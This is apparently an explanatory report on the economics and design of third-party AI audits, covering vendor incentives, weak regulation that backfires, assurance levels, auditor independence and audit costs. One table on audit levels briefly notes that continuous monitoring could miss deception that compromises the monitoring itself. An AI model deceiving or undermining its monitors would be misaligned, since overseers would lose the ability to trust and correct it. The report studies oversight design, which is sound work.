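Even with an honest auditor, a product can be unsafe if the vendor can meet the standard without preventing much harm. In Burnat and Davidson's model, an AI vendor chooses how open its system is to inspection and how much to do to prevent harm. Customers insist on a minimum of openness, such as a set of documents or standard test results. The vendor provides exactly that minimum, because anything more costs money and gives others evidence to use against it.

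How much harm it prevents is a separate decision. In the model,

harm prevention = (penalty ÷ cost of prevention) × (exposure through records and customers' monitoring + exposure through independent audits).

Exposure is, roughly, the vendor's risk that evidence of harm will lead to a penalty. Customers could increase exposure by monitoring the system closely. But a customer that has built its business around one vendor's system can't easily leave, so it has less use for evidence of a problem and monitors less. The vendor then has less reason to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance", in which the documents are in order but the product is still more dangerous than it should be.

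Their worked example starts from a 0.60 probability of harm, and each unit of prevention lowers the probability by the same amount.

| Setting | Cost of switching vendor | Strength of independent audit | Customer's monitoring | Harm prevention | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier to switch, no audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
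| Easier to switch, strong audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Monitoring falls to zero in the last row because no harm is left to detect. The vendor's openness is 0.20 in all three rows, so a buyer comparing the paperwork would see no difference.

Independent audit rights work because they create exposure that the vendor doesn't control and that doesn't depend on the customer. In the example, an audit of strength 0.42 is enough to eliminate the harm, however hard it is to switch vendors. Burnat and Davidson describe audit rights as the strongest single remedy in the model, but only if the auditor has real access and somebody enforces the findings. They acknowledge that auditors and companies can both benefit from an audit that only looks rigorous, and that such an audit adds little strength.

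In the model, a weak audit deters more vendors than a strong one for each unit of harm it prevents, because vendors face higher expected penalties on all the harm they still cause. Suppose an audit has a strength of only 0.1 and switching is hard. The probability of harm falls from 0.37 to 0.28, about a quarter of the reduction a strong audit achieves. But the benefit a vendor needs to stay in the market rises from about 0.12 to 0.155, more than two-fifths of the way to the 0.20 it needs under a strong audit. These numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out the audit's own fee.

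Paperwork has some value in this model. If customers or the law doubled the required openness to 0.40, the probability of harm would fall to about 0.25 even without an audit, because better records make harm easier to prove. This offers some hope for the EU's rules, under which most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess themselves. Burnat and Davidson also recommend incident reporting and liability for actual harm, since both can pressure a vendor that keeps inspectors out.

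### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

Many AI products are made by two companies, one that builds a general-purpose model and one that adapts it for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a low safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the product less safe than having no standard.

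In their simplest model, the model provider first brings the product to some level of safety, and the downstream company may then add more. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals the final level of safety. The two companies share the revenue, and each pays for its own safety work at a cost equal to the square of what it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each company earns

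half of the final safety level − (safety it adds)².

The table applies their equations to four sets of rules, keeping the equal split.

| Minimum safety required | Provider adds | Downstream company adds | Final safety | Provider earns | Downstream company earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the downstream company | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
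| 1 from the downstream company | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the provider, 1 from the downstream company | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 lowers the product's safety to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded that level. The provider knows that the downstream company must reach 0.49 or leave the market, so it can stop investing in safety and leave that work to the downstream company. In the paper's version of this case, the companies also renegotiate how they share the revenue, and safety again ends at 0.49.

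That fall is tiny, but the same equations imply a larger one when the standard is lower. With an equal revenue split, a standard just above 0.375 would reduce final safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the provider does better by investing as before, so the rule changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. They also find the effect in simulations where the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

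A strict standard for the downstream company makes the product safer, but the provider does just enough to keep that company in business and takes all the profit. If an audit then cost more than the provider had expected, the downstream company would have no profit left to pay for it.

Regulating both companies can make both better off. Each gets half of the revenue from the other's safety work, so each would like the other to do more. Without a law, they might agree to add 0.5 each, but once the provider had done so, the downstream company would earn more by adding only 0.25. A binding standard prevents it from reneging, which is one reason companies might sincerely ask for regulation.

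Lenient auditors can turn a strict law into a weak one. If the law required a safety level of 1 but auditors accepted 0.4 from the downstream company and checked nothing at the provider, final safety would be 0.4, compared with 0.5 without a law. New York City's hiring law is vulnerable to a similar problem because it places duties on employers but not on vendors. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models and of high-risk systems, which is closer to the last row of the table.

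The model assumes that customers notice safety and pay for it. Where safety mostly protects outsiders, such as rejected job applicants, companies have little reason to invest in it unless a law requires it. A weak rule is then less likely to backfire, because there is little voluntary safety work for it to displace.

### How to make audits more reliable

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for frontier developers. The cost figures are their rough estimates.

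| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its normal interface, plus limited internal information | Differences between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Several months | Some of a model's inner workings, training records, safety documents and staff | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
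| 3 | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | As above, with checks on computer hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible. The Illinois audit does not match any single level. Its auditors get access to documents similar to that at the second level, but the audit need not include the model tests that are part of even the first.

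Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests and run them where the company can't watch. The company would promise not to keep the questions or train its models on them, and the auditor could include marked data that would later reveal whether the company had broken that promise. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion. A finding would lapse once the company significantly changed the system.

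To keep auditors independent, the same proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, require waiting periods for people who move between the auditor and the company, and make auditors disclose other financial ties. It would also limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15%, but an auditor with only a handful of frontier developers as clients could hardly meet it. Brundage and colleagues would let experts who own shares in AI companies help with narrow technical tasks if they disclose their holdings. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they have an interest in demand for audits, though stricter rules would apply to them too.

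Evaluators have begun to write such rules for themselves. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on frontier companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. The evaluators would keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no reward that depends on their findings.

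In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in the forum's detailed standard misses recent jobs at an AI company, past consulting and pending job offers. It also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. Bak-Coleman concludes that the evaluations are captured, but these gaps show only that evaluators could have a reason to be lenient. In Gujarat, researchers found out whether auditors had been lenient by measuring the pollution themselves. A similar check on AI evaluators would be more useful than a longer list of forbidden relationships.

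The most direct remedy is to stop companies from choosing and paying their auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit assessors and fund their work. It says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors that companies select. This overlooks the American and British government testers, although they also work by agreement with the developers. Brundage and colleagues want research into other ways of paying auditors, and a body to inspect the auditors' work, like the one Congress created for accounting firms after Enron.

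Inspectors can also gain by announcing their plans. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator that checks whether companies have really removed people's data from trained AI models. The regulator gets more compliance for the money it spends if it commits in advance to how intensively it will inspect than if it keeps this secret, because a company can respond to a threat it knows about. Inspectors can announce that they will run many tests and still keep the questions private.

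None of these measures helps if the audit tests for the wrong harm or nobody has to act on the findings. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law as too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

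Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The article also reports CDT's concern that industry proposals mostly address catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. On this view, a useful mandate needs a scope that matches the harm, tests that measure what they are supposed to, and a duty to fix the problems auditors find. The Gujarat results support the duty to fix problems, since emissions fell most at the plants where the regulator was likely to act.

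### Do better audits deter more?

A more thorough audit takes more work, so its fee is higher, and a higher fee stops more deployments. The table shows this trade-off in the running example at a captured share of 0.25.

| Cost of audit | Who pays | Harm removed | Deployments that stop | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The firm | 10% | 8% | +1.28 |
| 8 | The firm | 10% | 32% | −2.80 |
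| 8 | The firm | 50% | 32% | +2.64 |
| 10 | The firm | 75% | 40% | +3.00 |
| 12 | The firm | 75% | 48% | −0.36 |
| 12 | The firm pays 8, the government 4 | 75% | 32% | +3.32 |

An audit that costs 12 and removes 75% of the harm prevents 15 of harm, for a net gain of 3, compared with 2 for an audit that costs 8 and prevents 10. But mandating the better audit lowers welfare, because the higher fee stops too many useful systems from being adopted. Mandating it produces higher welfare than mandating the original audit only if it costs less than about 10.2. If the government pays the extra 4, the mandate has a better effect on welfare than in any other row, ignoring the cost of raising the money.

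The first row shows that a cheap, nearly useless audit can appear to work. The harm it prevents is worth exactly what the audit costs, so the whole gain comes from the fee, which discourages the adoption of a few systems that were not worth having.

Some improvements cost little. Suppose auditors remove only 10% of the harm because nobody checks their work, and a regulator starts repeating one audit in ten at the firms' expense. The average cost rises from 8 to 8.8. If the threat of a second audit makes all auditors careful enough to remove half of the harm, a loss of 2.80 becomes a gain of 1.62. The Gujarat experiment makes it plausible that auditors would become much more honest, but they might not remove this much more of the harm.

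Paying auditors from a central fund can stop them from worrying about their next contract, but if each firm still pays the full price of its audit into the fund, the mandate deters as many deployments as before. The Gujarat experiment can't show how plants would have reacted to a larger bill, because the central pool paid the auditors.

Frontier developers can afford even the higher assurance levels, but a second-level audit takes months, so a rule that held back each model until its audit was finished would cause long delays. A hiring-software vendor with $1 million in revenue could not pay for even the cheapest of the four levels. Better audits for such companies would have to come from random re-checks, shared testing tools or public money.
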